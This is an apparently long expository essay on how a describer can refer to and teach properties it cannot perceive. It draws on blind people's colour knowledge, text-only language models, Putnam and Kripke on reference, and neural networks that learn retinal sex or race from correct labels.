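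Sometimes a teacher perceives the same things as the learner but arranges them differently. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) used computer programs to teach 480 people to sort the cells of a grid, or pictures of dinosaurs, into categories. The program labelled one example of each category, choosing the most central one on its map of the items. The researchers had scrambled this map to different degrees by swapping items, but every label was still correct. They used a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well the program's map matched the learner's. Each 0.1 increase in the correlation was associated with a rise in learners' accuracy of about 2.1 percentage points for the grid and 1.4 for the dinosaurs.

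Those estimates are rough, since each comes from only about a dozen versions of the program, but the cause of the effect is clear. The program chose examples that were typical on its own map but odd on the learner's, like someone teaching a child the word "bird" by pointing at a penguin. More examples should reduce the problem. The demonstrators in the game with the robot largely avoided it because they chose objects by value, not by how typical they looked.

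### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth have never seen colour, so what they know about it shows how much a describer can learn from language. Locke expected this to be very little. According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), he thought a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might suppose that "yellow" meant their texture.

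For their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Young blind children also understand that someone can look without seeing.

Blind adults know much more, including which colours resemble each other. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) examined whether they also understand how colour works. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that they do, and that blind people, like sighted people, expect two bananas to be the same colour and understand why. They also think two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that they can reason this way about kinds of object that are new to them.

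Blind people's knowledge of particular colours is patchier. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), report that only half of the blind participants in one study called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. A blind person can't infer that a banana is yellow from how it is used, so they have to hear the fact and remember it.

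*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which sighted and blind people judged how similar colours were from their names. The similarities were reflected in part of the visual cortex in sighted people, but in areas related to language in blind people. The two groups can thus make similar judgements about colours while representing them differently. This is some evidence that blind people don't usually think of colours through another sense, though some may, as Locke's studious man did when he compared scarlet to a trumpet.

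Even associations that seem to come from seeing can spread through language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Jonauskaite and colleagues found that colour-blind people associate colours with nearly the same emotions as everyone else, whether they read the colour's name or see a patch of it. The token teacher could therefore accurately describe what people feel about red and still be unable to pick out a red token.

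### Inferring what an animal looks like

Blind people may have this knowledge because they remember what sighted people tell them. Kim, Elli and Bedny tested this explanation in 2019 by asking twenty adults blind from birth and twenty sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by colour, by skin texture and by shape. If blind people rely on descriptions, the two groups should agree most about the feature that is easiest to describe.

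To find out which it was, the researchers compared the words sighted people used for their piles. The index in the table is roughly the chance that two people used the same word. Agreement between the groups is again a correlation.

| Feature | How consistently sighted people described it | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
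| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The results are the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and are shaped like birds. The same method fails for colour. Sighted people put the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, a grouping that no one could infer from knowledge of zoology. The blind group's colour piles slightly followed biological relationships, unlike the sighted group's, so some blind participants may have been applying a method that works for shape to colour, where it does not work.

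Language can also leave out finer differences within a group. When sighted participants sorted animals by skin texture, they put the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig in a separate pile, and blind participants did not. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups' similarity judgements differ more for birds and mammals than for places, probably because sighted people in industrial societies judge animals largely by appearance. People who live closer to nature pay more attention to how animals behave, and nobody yet knows whether blind and sighted bird experts would agree more closely.

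Hauptman and colleagues found a similar kind of inference about manufactured objects. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours objects such as a book of fairy tales or an instruction manual were likely to have. The average correlation between a blind person's answers and those of a sighted reference group was 0.59, compared with 0.72 for sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to objects for which colour serves a purpose, but they explained their answers differently. One sighted person said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person reasoned that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

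### What a blind describer could teach

These studies suggest what blind people could easily teach and what would be hard, though none of them tested blind people as teachers. For example, a child might see colours normally but not have learned their names. A blind teacher could explain that six colours form a circle in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple. The child could arrange six crayons in a circle by similarity but would not know where to start naming them or which way to go round. With six starting points and two directions, there are twelve ways to match the names to the crayons.

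If the teacher adds that ripe tomatoes are red, and the child has seen one, the other names could still run around the circle in either direction. Learning that lemons are yellow would settle the direction, but learning that grass is green would not, because green is opposite red either way. Real colours are not evenly spaced, so a child with a good eye might need fewer hints, but some known examples would still make the task much easier. These examples are exactly the arbitrary facts that blind people know least reliably. A blind teacher may describe the circle perfectly and still match the names to the wrong crayons because of one mistake about the colour of lemons.

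### Models trained only on text

A language model trained only on text has less perceptual information than a blind person, who can feel a banana's shape and smell it. Like Mary in her black-and-white room, it can have a great deal of information about colour without any experience of it. Hauptman and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 their questions about colourful objects. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. Like the human participants, it gave more colours to objects for which colour has a purpose.

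The object names came in pairs with similar shapes, such as the book of fairy tales and the manual. When the researchers looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people (0.6) but showed no clear agreement with sighted people (0.23). The comparison is rough, with only 30 pairs, but the result would make sense if sighted people were partly remembering actual books while blind people and GPT-4 were working from what books are for. GPT-4's explanations could still sound like a sighted person's. It wrote of instruction manuals, "Most I’ve seen usually have a base color", so a describer's claim to have seen something is evidently poor evidence that it has.

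Hauptman and colleagues say this version of GPT-4 was trained only on text. This is hard to verify, because OpenAI has not published the training data and introduced GPT-4 as a model that could also take images. Smaller models make mistakes that look more like the result of learning from text. For instance, they may call bananas green because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Blind people don't seem to be misled by this.

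In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. The models matched people best on qualities that do not depend directly on the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is, less well on sensory qualities, and worst on qualities related to moving the body. Models also trained on images did better on visual qualities. This is good evidence that the text these models learned from left gaps in their knowledge of sensation and movement, but rating how visual a thing is does not test whether a model could teach somebody to recognise it.

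### Pictures from a model that has never seen one

*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing text-only models as teachers. Because the models produce only text, the researchers asked them to write programs that draw shapes, objects and whole scenes, then ran the programs to get pictures. Some of the pictures were recognisable, and the models could often improve them when asked to revise the code. The pictures did not look like photographs, and the models had particular trouble with textures and exact shapes.

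The researchers then used the pictures to train a vision network without labels. In this kind of training, the network receives two altered copies of one picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and learns to represent them as more alike than copies of different pictures. Afterwards, the network's representations were of some use for sorting photographs by what they showed, even though it had not been trained on any photographs.

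This resembles the demonstrations in the game with the robot. The language model supplied examples, and the network found the visual features in them itself. But it is uncertain how much the language model's knowledge of the visible world contributed to the success. In 2021, some of the same researchers had shown that a vision network can learn useful features even from pictures of structured noise, which depict nothing, so any varied set of edges and shapes may teach a network something about seeing. A sharper test would be whether a network learns to recognise an unfamiliar object, such as an axolotl, better from a text-only model's drawings of it than from drawings of something else.

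A model that can see what it describes may still describe it poorly. In *Describe Me an Auklet*, Noble and Ilinykh (2023) trained one network to describe bird species and another to recognise them from descriptions. The describer had labelled photographs of all 200 species and human-written descriptions of 180. It then described the remaining twenty, which the learner had never seen. The learner identified 19.1% of new photographs of these birds from one human description of each species, but only 8.6% from the network's best descriptions. Guessing among all 200 species would have given 0.5%.

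The describer had photographs that showed what distinguished the species, but it was trained to produce likely words, and the most likely words fit many birds. Even the descriptions that taught the learner best contained phrases such as "a bird with wings". Another way of generating text added more distinctive details, but the learner did worse with it, possibly because the sentences were unlike the human ones the learner had trained on.

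## Referring to a property one cannot recognise

A person blind from birth who says that tomatoes are red is talking about the same colour as everyone else, even though they could not pick out a red tomato. The token teacher can talk about red too. Neither can recognise the colour, so something other than their own perception must connect the word "red" to it.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed a more everyday case in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he thought of each only as a common deciduous tree. But when he said "elm" he meant elms, and if he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong.

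Putnam explained this by the "division of linguistic labour". Many people care whether their wedding ring is really gold, but only a few know how to test it. The others can use "gold" for the same metal without learning the tests because they rely on these experts. Philosophers call this reliance deference. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to run.

Putnam argued that a speaker's own ideas do not settle what a word applies to. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth where everyone uses "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. Someone there is an exact copy of Putnam, with the same thoughts and the same ignorance of trees. When the copy says "elm", he means beeches, because the people he relies on use the word for beeches. Putnam thought a speaker must still have some competence with a word to mean what others mean by it, and a colour-blind person who knows that ripe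 tomatoes and stop signs are red has enough.

Deference works only if somebody can tell the things apart. In another of Putnam's stories, the lakes of Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that "water" on Earth applied only to H₂O even then, because people had attached the word to the liquid around them, and it applied to whatever was the same liquid, whether or not anyone could check.

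### Naming something by samples or effects

Saul Kripke, who reached similar conclusions independently, distinguishes in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) between giving the meaning of a word and fixing its reference, which is settling what it applies to. For example, people identify light as "whatever, out in the world, affects our eyes in a certain way". This description picks out the thing that people then call light, but it isn't what "light" means, since there would still be light if everyone were blind. Gray (2006) thinks that "light" and "heat" differ from words like "gold" in ways that count against Kripke's view that such words have no descriptive meaning, but agrees with him that such a description can pick light out.

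A describer can use this method for things that nobody perceives. Kripke mentions electricity, which people first identified as the cause of certain experimental effects. Someone could similarly use samples to introduce "gold" as the name of the substance that makes up all, or almost all, of the items over there. Jody Azzouni adds that when the samples are events, such as cases of an illness, we more often name the kind of thing that causes them. A doctor in 1800 could point to patients with consumption and mean by "this disease" whatever was making them ill. The cause was a bacterium that nobody identified until 1882.

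*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) explains that once some people have fixed what a word refers to, they pass on the ability to use it simply by talking to others. So people who have never seen gold can still talk about it.

The token teacher could use this method even if nobody had taught them the word "red". They could say, "Let R be the property that the A tokens share and the B tokens lack." If this succeeds, R is redness, and the teacher has named a property they have never perceived. But it succeeds only if the A tokens have something in common, if "share" has a definite sense here, and if one shared property stands out from any others they share.

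### Samples with nothing in common

Kripke says "almost all" of the items because a few may be fool's gold, which people can later reject. If the samples are more mixed, he thinks people may, for example, say that there are two kinds of gold or give up the word. Jade is a real example. Putnam points out that the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but quite different chemical compositions. He adds that the cases of some diseases have turned out to share only their symptoms.

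Sometimes a term has no property to refer to. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, gives the example of witches. The people accused of witchcraft were victims of prejudice, and nothing about them made them a distinct kind. Similarly, if the maker had printed the tags at random, the A tokens would have only their tags in common, and R would name no property of their appearance. The teacher could not discover this by looking at the tokens.

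The result is less clear when the samples do have something in common but the speaker is wrong about what it is. Reinikainen discusses a story by Amie Thomasson in which ornithologists find what seems to be a new race of sparrow in the Florida Keys and call it the "Key sparrow". The birds are actually robots planted by a birdwatcher. Thomasson thinks we would say there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists have accidentally named the robots, which share a maker and a design.

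If he is right, a describer can refer to a property despite serious mistakes about it. A teacher who believes that the A tokens differ from the B tokens in weight could still use "R" to refer to redness. If Thomasson is right, this would depend on whether the belief about weight was part of what the teacher meant by "R".

### The same in what respect?

Putnam says that two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and agree in their important physical properties. Scientists may take a long time to find out whether they do, so people can mean "the same liquid as this" long before they can check. But he also says that which properties are important depends on people's interests. Usually we care what a liquid is made of, but "water" may mean pure H₂O in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had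 silicon-based chemistry, Putnam thinks whether they were tigers would depend on the context.

So a describer can leave science to work out which things are the same, but the respect in which they should be the same depends on somebody's interests. A dyer who wants to reorder the dye and a designer who wants matching tokens could both point at the A tokens, say "more of the same", and want different things.

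### One sample, many properties

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein shows that a learner can misread pointing. He imagines someone defining "two" by pointing to two nuts. The learner might think "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. If the speaker points at a person and says their name, the learner might take it for the name of a colour, or even of a point of the compass. Saying "this number is called two" helps only if the learner already understands "number".

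Wittgenstein also considers someone who points first to the colour of a vase and then to its shape. They may say that they concentrated on the colour the first time, but Wittgenstein asks how one does that. Topological Media Lab's *Aphorism 31-38*, a commentary on this passage, concludes that pointing is ambiguous in every case we can imagine. The token teacher cannot see how the tokens differ in colour, and so is in a worse position than the person with the vase, because the teacher cannot concentrate on that difference.

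In his best-known example, from *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist studying an unfamiliar language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it could instead apply to a brief stage in a rabbit's life or a collection of attached rabbit parts, since both are present wherever a rabbit is. *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* quotes him as saying that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits is assuming that the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. According to Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, Quine used this example to argue that there is no fact of the matter about what such words refer to.

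Seeing more rabbits will not help the linguist decide whether "gavagai" means a rabbit, a rabbit stage or a rabbit part, since every rabbit has stages and parts. For the same reason, a learner who only has to say "gavagai" at the right moments doesn't need to choose between these meanings. Quine's problem also affects everyone's words equally, including those of people who can see.

The qua problem causes more trouble in practice. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, whom Reinikainen quotes, point out that an echidna is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. If someone points at an echidna and names "this kind of animal", it is unclear which kind they have named. The problem is to explain what makes the speaker name the animal as ("qua" in Latin) an echidna and not as a mammal. Further examples can help. Saying that a dog is not of this kind rules out mammals and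 vertebrates, and saying that a platypus is not rules out monotremes.

### Red, long wavelengths or one workshop

The A tokens raise the same problem. Suppose that one workshop dyed all the red tokens in the heap and another dyed all the green ones. The A tokens are then all red, they all reflect the long wavelengths of visible light well, and they all come from the first workshop. None of the B tokens has any of these properties. Within the heap, "the property that the A tokens share" fits all three equally well, but they come apart for new tokens:

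| New token | Red | Reflects long wavelengths well | Dyed in the first workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, from the second workshop | yes | yes | no |
| White, undyed | no | yes | no |
| Blue, from the first workshop | no | no | yes |

If the maker tagged the first of these "A" and the second "B", the samples would rule out both the workshop and the wavelengths. But a teacher who cannot see red would not know to ask for a red token from the second workshop. Endless stranger properties are also candidates, such as being either red, or blue and made on a Tuesday. If the heap has forty tokens and the teacher has read out twenty tags, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, ways to divide the other twenty that fit the tags read so far.

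The teacher could defer to the maker and use "R" for whatever property the maker was marking. If the maker labelled the tokens by colour, "R" refers to redness, whatever else the tokens have in common. If the maker copied the codes from the workshops' delivery notes, "R" refers to the property of coming from the first workshop.

Another option is to add a word and speak of "the colour that the A tokens share". Devitt and Sterelny favour this kind of solution, in which the speaker gives a sample and describes what kind of thing is being named. Reinikainen objects that the words in the description must have got their own reference somehow, and that they cannot all have needed an earlier description. This is a problem for a theory of how language began, but not for a teacher who can borrow the word "colour" from other people. The teacher must still know that "colour" is the right word to borrow.

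### What might narrow the choice

Reinikainen's own solution relies on natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature whether or not anybody has a word for them. He argues that a speaker who points at a cat names the kind that explains the vast majority of the properties they perceive in it and why these occur together. Being a cat accounts for the whiskers, the hunting and the cuteness, while being a mammal accounts for only some of what the speaker perceives. The speaker doesn't need to know any of this or be able to recognise another cat.

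This could work for a blind person who strokes a cat, feels its whiskers and hears it purr, because being a cat explains these properties too. It helps much less with the tokens. The colour-blind teacher perceives only their size, shape and material, which are the same for A and B, so redness explains none of these. Reinikainen also says that a common maker, design and materials unite a kind of artefact, so the teacher's word might refer to the tokens' workshop rather than their colour. The solution therefore assumes that the describer perceives some effects of the target property, and that the property belongs to a real kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* treats it as an open question which scientific kinds are natural in this sense.

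David Lewis proposed a more general constraint in the 1980s. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another. The most natural are the basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, and the longer another property's definition in those terms, the less natural it is. On his view, a word refers to the candidate that best combines being natural with fitting the way people use the word. This rules out candidates such as "red, or else blue and made on a Tuesday", even if speakers never think about naturalness.

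However, Lewis's proposal may not select red. Many different mixtures of wavelengths look red to people, so a definition of redness in terms of physics would be long and untidy. "Reflects long wavelengths well" is much shorter and probably more natural by Lewis's standard. The describer has to do very little under his proposal, but it assumes that the describer wants a natural property. It also covers only what the words refer to, so a learner might still form some other concept from the same samples.

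In practice, people mostly understand one another because they find the same properties noticeable. Reinikainen cites Paul Bloom's observation that children learn "dog" before "animal", and find it more natural to classify a new object at the level of "dog" than at a broader one. A child who hears someone call an echidna an echidna is therefore unlikely to take the word to mean "vertebrate". Similarly, a person with ordinary colour vision who hears the teacher's verdicts would probably think of red long before wavelengths or workshops.

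The teacher need not share this tendency, as long as both the maker who assigned the codes and the learner who hears them do. But a learner with very different perception may not share it. Honeybees, for example, see ultraviolet light but see red poorly. If the first workshop's dye reflected ultraviolet, a bee that got sugar from the A tokens could learn to choose them by a property that neither the maker nor the teacher could see. It would make no mistakes until somebody brought in a red token with a different dye.

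### Meaning elms and finding one

A speaker can refer to something without enabling the listener to recognise it. Suppose Putnam told a friend who had never heard of elms that the elms in his town were dying. The friend could ask what was killing the elms and repeat the news to others. A hundred people could pass it on, all meaning elms, though none of them could find an elm in a wood. The label "glunk" in Burnston's example has the same limitation. Similarly, someone can ask an AI system for an honest report without being able to recognise one.

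Kripke saw that this loss matters more for some words than for others. It hardly matters how different people identify gold, as long as they mean the same metal. But a blind man who uses "light" for the same thing as everyone else still seems to have lost a great deal, perhaps enough for us to say that he has a different concept. Kripke says something similar about a person who can detect heat only with an instrument. Reinikainen, who separates reference from recognition more sharply than most, still says that language about the world would be pretty useless if we had no reliable way to recognise what our words refer to.

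Putnam could still have helped a child learn to recognise elms by taking them to an arboretum and reading out the labels on the trees. The child might have noticed that elm leaves are lopsided at the base, and could then have found an elm in a wood, which Putnam could not do.

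## Correct labels from someone who cannot see the difference

At the arboretum, Putnam could have given the child correct labels because a botanist had already identified the trees by sight. But a label can be correct even when nobody can see the difference it marks, as long as somebody knows the answer another way. The best-known example involves photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

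### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Doctors have looked into living eyes since the mid-nineteenth century without learning to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, labelled with facts such as each patient's age, blood pressure and sex. The network for sex had an AUC of 0.97 in each of two groups of new patients. The work appeared in a journal in 2018 and surprised many eye specialists.

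AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen man's photograph higher for being male than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give 0.5, while this network would rank about 97 of every 100 man-woman pairs correctly.

Other groups soon did the same with labels from other sources. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) took its labels mostly from a central health registry. The clinicians who ran the study wrote no code and used an automated service from Google, and their network classified 86.5% of new photographs correctly. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) took its labels from national identity cards in Singapore. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk,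 Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) included as many patients as possible from a Swiss eye clinic, regardless of disease or picture quality.

A more recent study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), studied only people whose diabetes had damaged their retinas. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, so the network could not rely on differences in these.

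| Study | People photographed | Photographs used in training | AUC for one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | British volunteers and American patients, mostly diabetic | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | British volunteers | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | Singapore residents aged 40 or over | 137,511 | 0.87 |
| Munk and colleagues | Patients at a Swiss eye clinic | 102,720 | 0.80 |
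| Delavari and colleagues (2025) | American patients with diabetic eye disease | 2,071 | 0.75 |

The networks with more labels did better, though the studies also differed in their patients and cameras. When Korot and colleagues tried their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different camera, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was right about 85.4% of the eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot at the centre of vision, but only 69.4% of those with disease there. It was also right about 77% of the photographs they had set aside because retina specialists considered them too poor to assess.

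Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, 2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs and asked which photograph in each pair came from a man. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than chance for a test of this size. Thirty-one people who had never worked with such photographs scored 52.0%. Because the task used pairs, these scores can be compared directly with the AUCs in the table.

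### How much a label can carry

Information theory explains how someone who cannot see a difference can still supply correct labels for it. A label, like the customer's colour word in the paint shop, carries as much information as the uncertainty it removes. If C is a patient's sex and L is the label, this amount, called their mutual information, is

I(C;L) = H(C) − H(C|L)

With equal numbers of men and women, the uncertainty H(C) is 1 bit before anyone reads the label. A label that is always correct removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information, while a label chosen by tossing a coin carries none.

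A result called the data processing inequality limits what a label can carry. If the labeller relies entirely on some source S, then

I(C;L) ≤ I(C;S)

Processing information cannot add to it. Someone who writes a summary of a football match from one newspaper report cannot include a goal the report left out, however carefully they read it. If a friend told them about the goal, they can include it, but then the newspaper was not their only source.

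The colour-blind teacher's other source is the tag, which carries 1 bit. Similarly, a clerk who copies "female" from an identity card passes on all the card's information about the patient's sex without looking at the retina. The inequality limits the label to the information in its source, but that source doesn't have to be what the describer perceives in the example.

The label can even describe a feeling. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients are in. The patients know how much their knees hurt and can say so without being able to read an X-ray.

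The same inequality applies to the learner. A network computes its verdict from the photograph, so the verdict cannot carry more information about the patient's sex than the photograph does. This makes it possible to work out a minimum for the photograph from the network's accuracy. If there are equally many men and women and a network is wrong 13.5% of the time, as Korot and colleagues' was, the uncertainty that remains after its verdict is at most

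−0.135 log₂ 0.135 − 0.865 log₂ 0.865 ≈ 0.57 bits

The verdicts therefore carry at least 0.43 bits each on average, so the photographs do too. The actual test set was 56% women, which lowers the figure to 0.42. A better network might extract more information from the photographs.

The ophthalmologists' guesses carried almost no information, but the difference could still have been present in what they saw, because people can receive information without knowing how to use it. Unlike the colour-blind teacher, they might have been able to see the difference if someone had told them what to look for.

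### Teaching people what the network had found

In 2023 nobody had a good description of how male and female retinas differ, so Delavari and colleagues used a neural network to find one. They trained it on 3,306 photographs and then applied two kinds of program to it. One highlighted the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's classification. The other altered photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, became more prominent.

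Pictures like these are open to interpretation, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 specific possible differences between men's and women's retinas and measured them in 100 new photographs. Nine appeared to be real. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five appeared again, two of them narrowly. In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

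In the first 100 photographs, men and women differed in the number of branches by slightly more than the typical variation among people of the same sex. In the second round of 400 photographs, the difference was only about a quarter of that variation. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335.

The ophthalmologists and the other participants then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, which consisted of a short presentation describing the differences and practice on 50 pairs of photographs, with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists chose correctly 65.9% of the time and the others 66.2%. Evidently their eyes had already been picking up at least part of the difference. The ophthalmologists' years of examining retinas gave them no advantage before or after the lesson.

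It is less clear what the participants had learned. Someone who counted the branches perfectly and always chose the retina with more would be right only about 58% of the time, assuming the counts follow bell curves. The participants may have done better by combining several differences, or they may have noticed something in the practice pairs that was not in the description. Everyone received both the description and the practice, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

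An earlier attempt was less successful. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) used an online quiz to teach people to look at the angle between certain blood vessels. After 50 practice photographs with feedback, more than 200 people averaged 54% on another 50, and the best scored around 70%. They judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. On the standard model of such judgements, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, so the difference between the two lessons is smaller than it looks.

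Neither lesson came close to conveying everything the networks use. The people in the 2023 experiment did nearly as well as the network that supplied their lesson, but that network had an AUC of only 0.73. Networks trained on far more labels do much better, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind their success as elusive.

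### A camera that teaches a radio

The retina specialists could see some of the difference after all, but the describer in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (2018) receives nothing in the cases that matter most. Mingmin Zhao and colleagues wanted to locate people's heads, elbows, knees and other body parts from radio waves, which pass through interior walls and bounce off human bodies. Nobody could label the radio recordings by hand, because the reflections don't look like a person.

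So they placed a camera beside the radio equipment and recorded people in plain view. An existing vision program found the joints in each video frame, and they used its output to label the radio signals from the same moment. The radio network learned to predict these labels without the video. They then moved people behind a wall, which none of the training examples had included. The camera could record only the wall, but the radio network could still locate the people's limbs, though somewhat less accurately than in the open.

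The network learned from the camera's labels which radio reflections go with which posture. It then applied this to people behind a wall, where the camera could not see them and provided no labels. This does not breach the data processing inequality, because the new radio signal carries its own information about the person. In the same way, someone who has learned from the colour-blind teacher that the A tokens are red can sort a token whose tag is missing, although the teacher cannot.

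The method depends on radio signals behaving in much the same way with or without a wall in between. A wall weakens the reflections but seems to leave most of their pattern intact. If it had scrambled them, the network would have made mistakes about people behind the wall, where the original camera could not reveal them. To check for such mistakes, the researchers had to add cameras that could see those people.

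### What else predicts the label

Correct labels do not guarantee that the learner acquires the concept the describer has in mind. Training rewards a network for using anything in its input that predicts the label. This may include a confound, which is something that accompanies the target concept in the training examples but is not part of it. The workshop that dyed all the red tokens is an example.

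Ophthalmologists offered many explanations for the retinal results. Dieck and colleagues report that most concerned anatomy, such as the thickness of the optic nerve or the layout of the blood vessels, but that someone also suggested, not very seriously, that the network was detecting mascara or eyelashes.

Suppose the mascara theory is right, and 60% of the women in a study wear mascara that leaves faint specks on the photograph, while none of the men do. A network that answers "woman" whenever it finds specks and "man" otherwise would be right about 60% of the women and all of the men, which is 80% overall if there are equal numbers of each. It would have learned nothing about retinas, and at a clinic that removes make-up first, its accuracy would fall to 50%. All the labels would be correct, and the calculation of bits would still hold, because the photographs would carry information about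 the patients' sex, but that information would be in the specks rather than the retina.

Dieck and colleagues tested some of the more serious explanations on their own network, which was 82.9% accurate. One explanation was genetic: most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which might leave a patchwork in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so cannot have this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so it did not seem to need the patchwork. However, people with Turner syndrome usually live as women and may well wear mascara, so this test does not count against the mascara theory.

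Other evidence suggests that at least some of what the networks use is anatomical. When Dieck and colleagues covered different parts of 120 photographs with grey squares, covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the classification in 80% of them. Betzler and colleagues' network had an AUC of only 0.69 on 649 photographs that did not show the optic disc. In a sample from Munk and colleagues, the network got 145 photographs right and 61 wrong when the optic disc and the macula, the area around the fovea, were visible, but 25 right and 29 wrong when they were not. There is no reason to expect specks of make-up to gather around the optic disc. The five differences that Delavari and colleagues measured also suggest that the networks use anatomy.

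These checks all start from a guess about what the network might be using. Someone has to think of mascara before they can look for it, and researchers can match men and women only on facts that somebody has recorded. Delavari and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that, even after matching, differences in lifestyle or access to health care could explain some of their result. A describer who could see the target difference could check more easily by looking at the learner's mistakes and noticing what they have in common.

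Sometimes the concept that the label stands for is also unclear. In the registry data that Korot and colleagues used, some people had updated their own entry, so the label mixed official and self-reported information. For one test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the genetic sex. The network's prediction matched the genetic sex and was counted as an error. One photograph doesn't prove what the network had learned, but it shows that a describer may have to choose between two concepts that agree in nearly every case.

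### Race in chest X-rays

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) gives a more worrying example. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays, using the race that patients had reported as the label. Radiologists cannot easily tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. Networks trained on one collection of X-rays did almost as well on collections from other hospitals. The work appeared in a journal in 2022 as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, and people usually cite it under Judy Gichoya's name.

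The researchers then looked for confounds. If a network relied only on how heavily built the patients were, the data processing inequality implies that it could do no better than the best prediction anyone could make from build. So they tried to predict race from other facts in the records:

| What the prediction used | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| The chest X-ray | 0.95–0.99 |
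| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| X-rays with the differences in bone density removed | 0.94–0.96 |

Banerjee and colleagues used a simple model to predict race from body mass index, and a better model might have predicted it slightly more accurately. Still, a gap this large makes it very unlikely that any of these facts accounts for most of the result. The networks also still worked on blurred, noisy and cropped images. Banerjee and colleagues could not identify which features the networks relied on. The label may not correspond to a single property, since they define race as a social category and not a biological one.

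Networks can learn such features even when they aren't trained to. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network only to detect disease, then froze all of its weights except those in the last layer and retrained that layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86. The earlier layers had therefore learned features that predict race, although the original training used no race labels.

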